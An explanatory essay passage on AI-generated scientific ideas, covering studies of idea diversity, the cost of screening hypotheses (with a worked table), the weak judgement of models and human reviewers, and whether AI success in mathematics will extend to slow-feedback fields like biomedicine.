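AI models can now easily produce ideas for open scientific questions. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked models 155 such questions and counted how many different ideas each model could give before it repeated itself or stopped making sense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 19 per question, and between 32 and 36 when it reasoned first. Combining several models produced more ideas. But an idea needed a coherence score of only 15 out of 100 from another model to count, and nobody tested whether any of the ideas worked.

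A single model eventually starts repeating its ideas. Of the 4,000 ideas that Si and colleagues' system generated for each topic, only about 200 were distinct. Even 200 are too many to test at a hundred hours each, so somebody has to choose which ones to test. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, warn that generating large numbers of hypotheses without a reliable way to check them could slow science down.

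Suppose 10 of 1,000 ideas are good, and a full test takes 103 hours, as it did for Si and colleagues. The table compares three ways of choosing which ideas to test.

| Screening | Good ideas tested | Bad ideas tested | Hours of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 103,000 |
| Passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones | 8 | 198 | about 21,200 |
| Passes 80% of good ideas and 2% of bad ones | 8 | 20 | about 2,900 |

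If only about 1 in 100 ideas is good, 96 percent of the ideas approved by a judge who is right 80 percent of the time are still bad. Rejecting more of the bad ideas saves seven eighths of the remaining work. An AI system can manage with much poorer judgement in mathematics, because the proof checker Lean rejects bad proofs with very little computation.

The model judges in Si and colleagues' first study were far less accurate than the ones in the table. They had to tell the best-rated quarter of ideas from the worst-rated quarter, and the best model was right 53.3 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. People are also poor judges of untested ideas, at least from a two-page proposal. One half of the human reviewers agreed with the other half only 56.1 percent of the time, and scores before and after the work was done were only weakly related in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those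 that had excited reviewers most beforehand tended to excite them less afterward.

Having an expert choose among the AI system's proposals still seemed to help. The proposals that one of the researchers picked by hand averaged 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for the system's own picks and 4.68 for the human ideas. Only 17 of the 49 proposals appeared in both selections. The higher average shows that the expert knew what other experts would like, but nobody has compared how the two selections performed in practice.

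More recent evidence on models' judgement is mixed. *ResearchBench* (2025) found that models did well at both composing and ranking hypotheses. But *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI reviewers of papers focused too much on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than experts did.

### Choosing the problem

People set the goals in all of the laboratory work, including the choice of breast cancer, the targets for the binders and the limits within which the yeast system could work. Models may be better at setting goals than their record suggests, since they have had few chances to try. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, the systems' ideas fully matched the human paper on 24 percent of the points about the research problem, but on only 5 percent of those about the gap in earlier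 work, the motivation or the method. The systems could often identify the rough direction of a group of papers, but much less often settled on the human researchers' specific reason for pursuing it.

The value of a problem may also become clear only after someone has solved it. According to Scientific American, Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, looks for discoveries that are useful, have a large impact and lead to further understanding. Nobody can check the last two on the day a discovery is announced, and Tao raised the same difficulty about Kepler's laws.

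CRISPR itself is a good example. Japanese researchers noticed its odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987. Experiments showed in 2007 that it protects bacteria from viruses, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. A committee scoring the 1987 observation for usefulness would have rated it close to zero. The enzyme system that Claude's agents found may also prove useful later, or it may turn out to be unimportant, and computing can't settle that without experiments.

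### Whether other fields will follow mathematics

Those who doubt that success in mathematics will spread to other fields point to how models acquired the skill. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and attempts at mathematics can be scored quickly and reliably. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), Zitnik contrasts this with biomedicine, where feedback is sparse, late and noisy. A failed experiment may mean that the hypothesis was wrong, the dose was too low or someone contaminated the sample. Such results are hard for a model to learn from, both in training and while it works.

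Mathur and colleagues also found that models' ability varied within science. A model that did well in one branch of physics could be weak in nanoscience, and models that produced many ideas on general questions did not always produce many on scientific ones. If skill doesn't carry over reliably between neighbouring sciences, we shouldn't assume it will carry over from number theory to medicine.

The opposite view is that much of science can be made to resemble mathematics. Computers can already run whole experiments in AI research, and simulations can replace some experiments in chemistry. Claude's binders show that designs made on a computer can work in the physical world more often than is usual in the field. Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of past projects to predict which new ideas will work. Even a moderately accurate predictor would save a lot of testing, as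 the table of screening methods shows.

Both views fit the evidence so far because their predictions differ mainly for fields where tests are slow. The successes have come where a laboratory or a program could test many candidates at once, which makes breadth a great advantage. Depth is harder to speed up. If growing the cells and measuring the result takes three weeks, and each round of experiments depends on the one before, a project can have at most 17 rounds a year, even if the laboratory runs a thousand experiments in each. A model can reduce the number of rounds needed by choosing better experiments, which again requires judgement.

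The doubters' case would be much weaker if AI ideas outperformed human ones in blind tests in a field without a fast verifier. Researchers could test this by reusing Si and colleagues' design with current models and with experts who submit their best ideas, instead of ideas they come up with within ten days.
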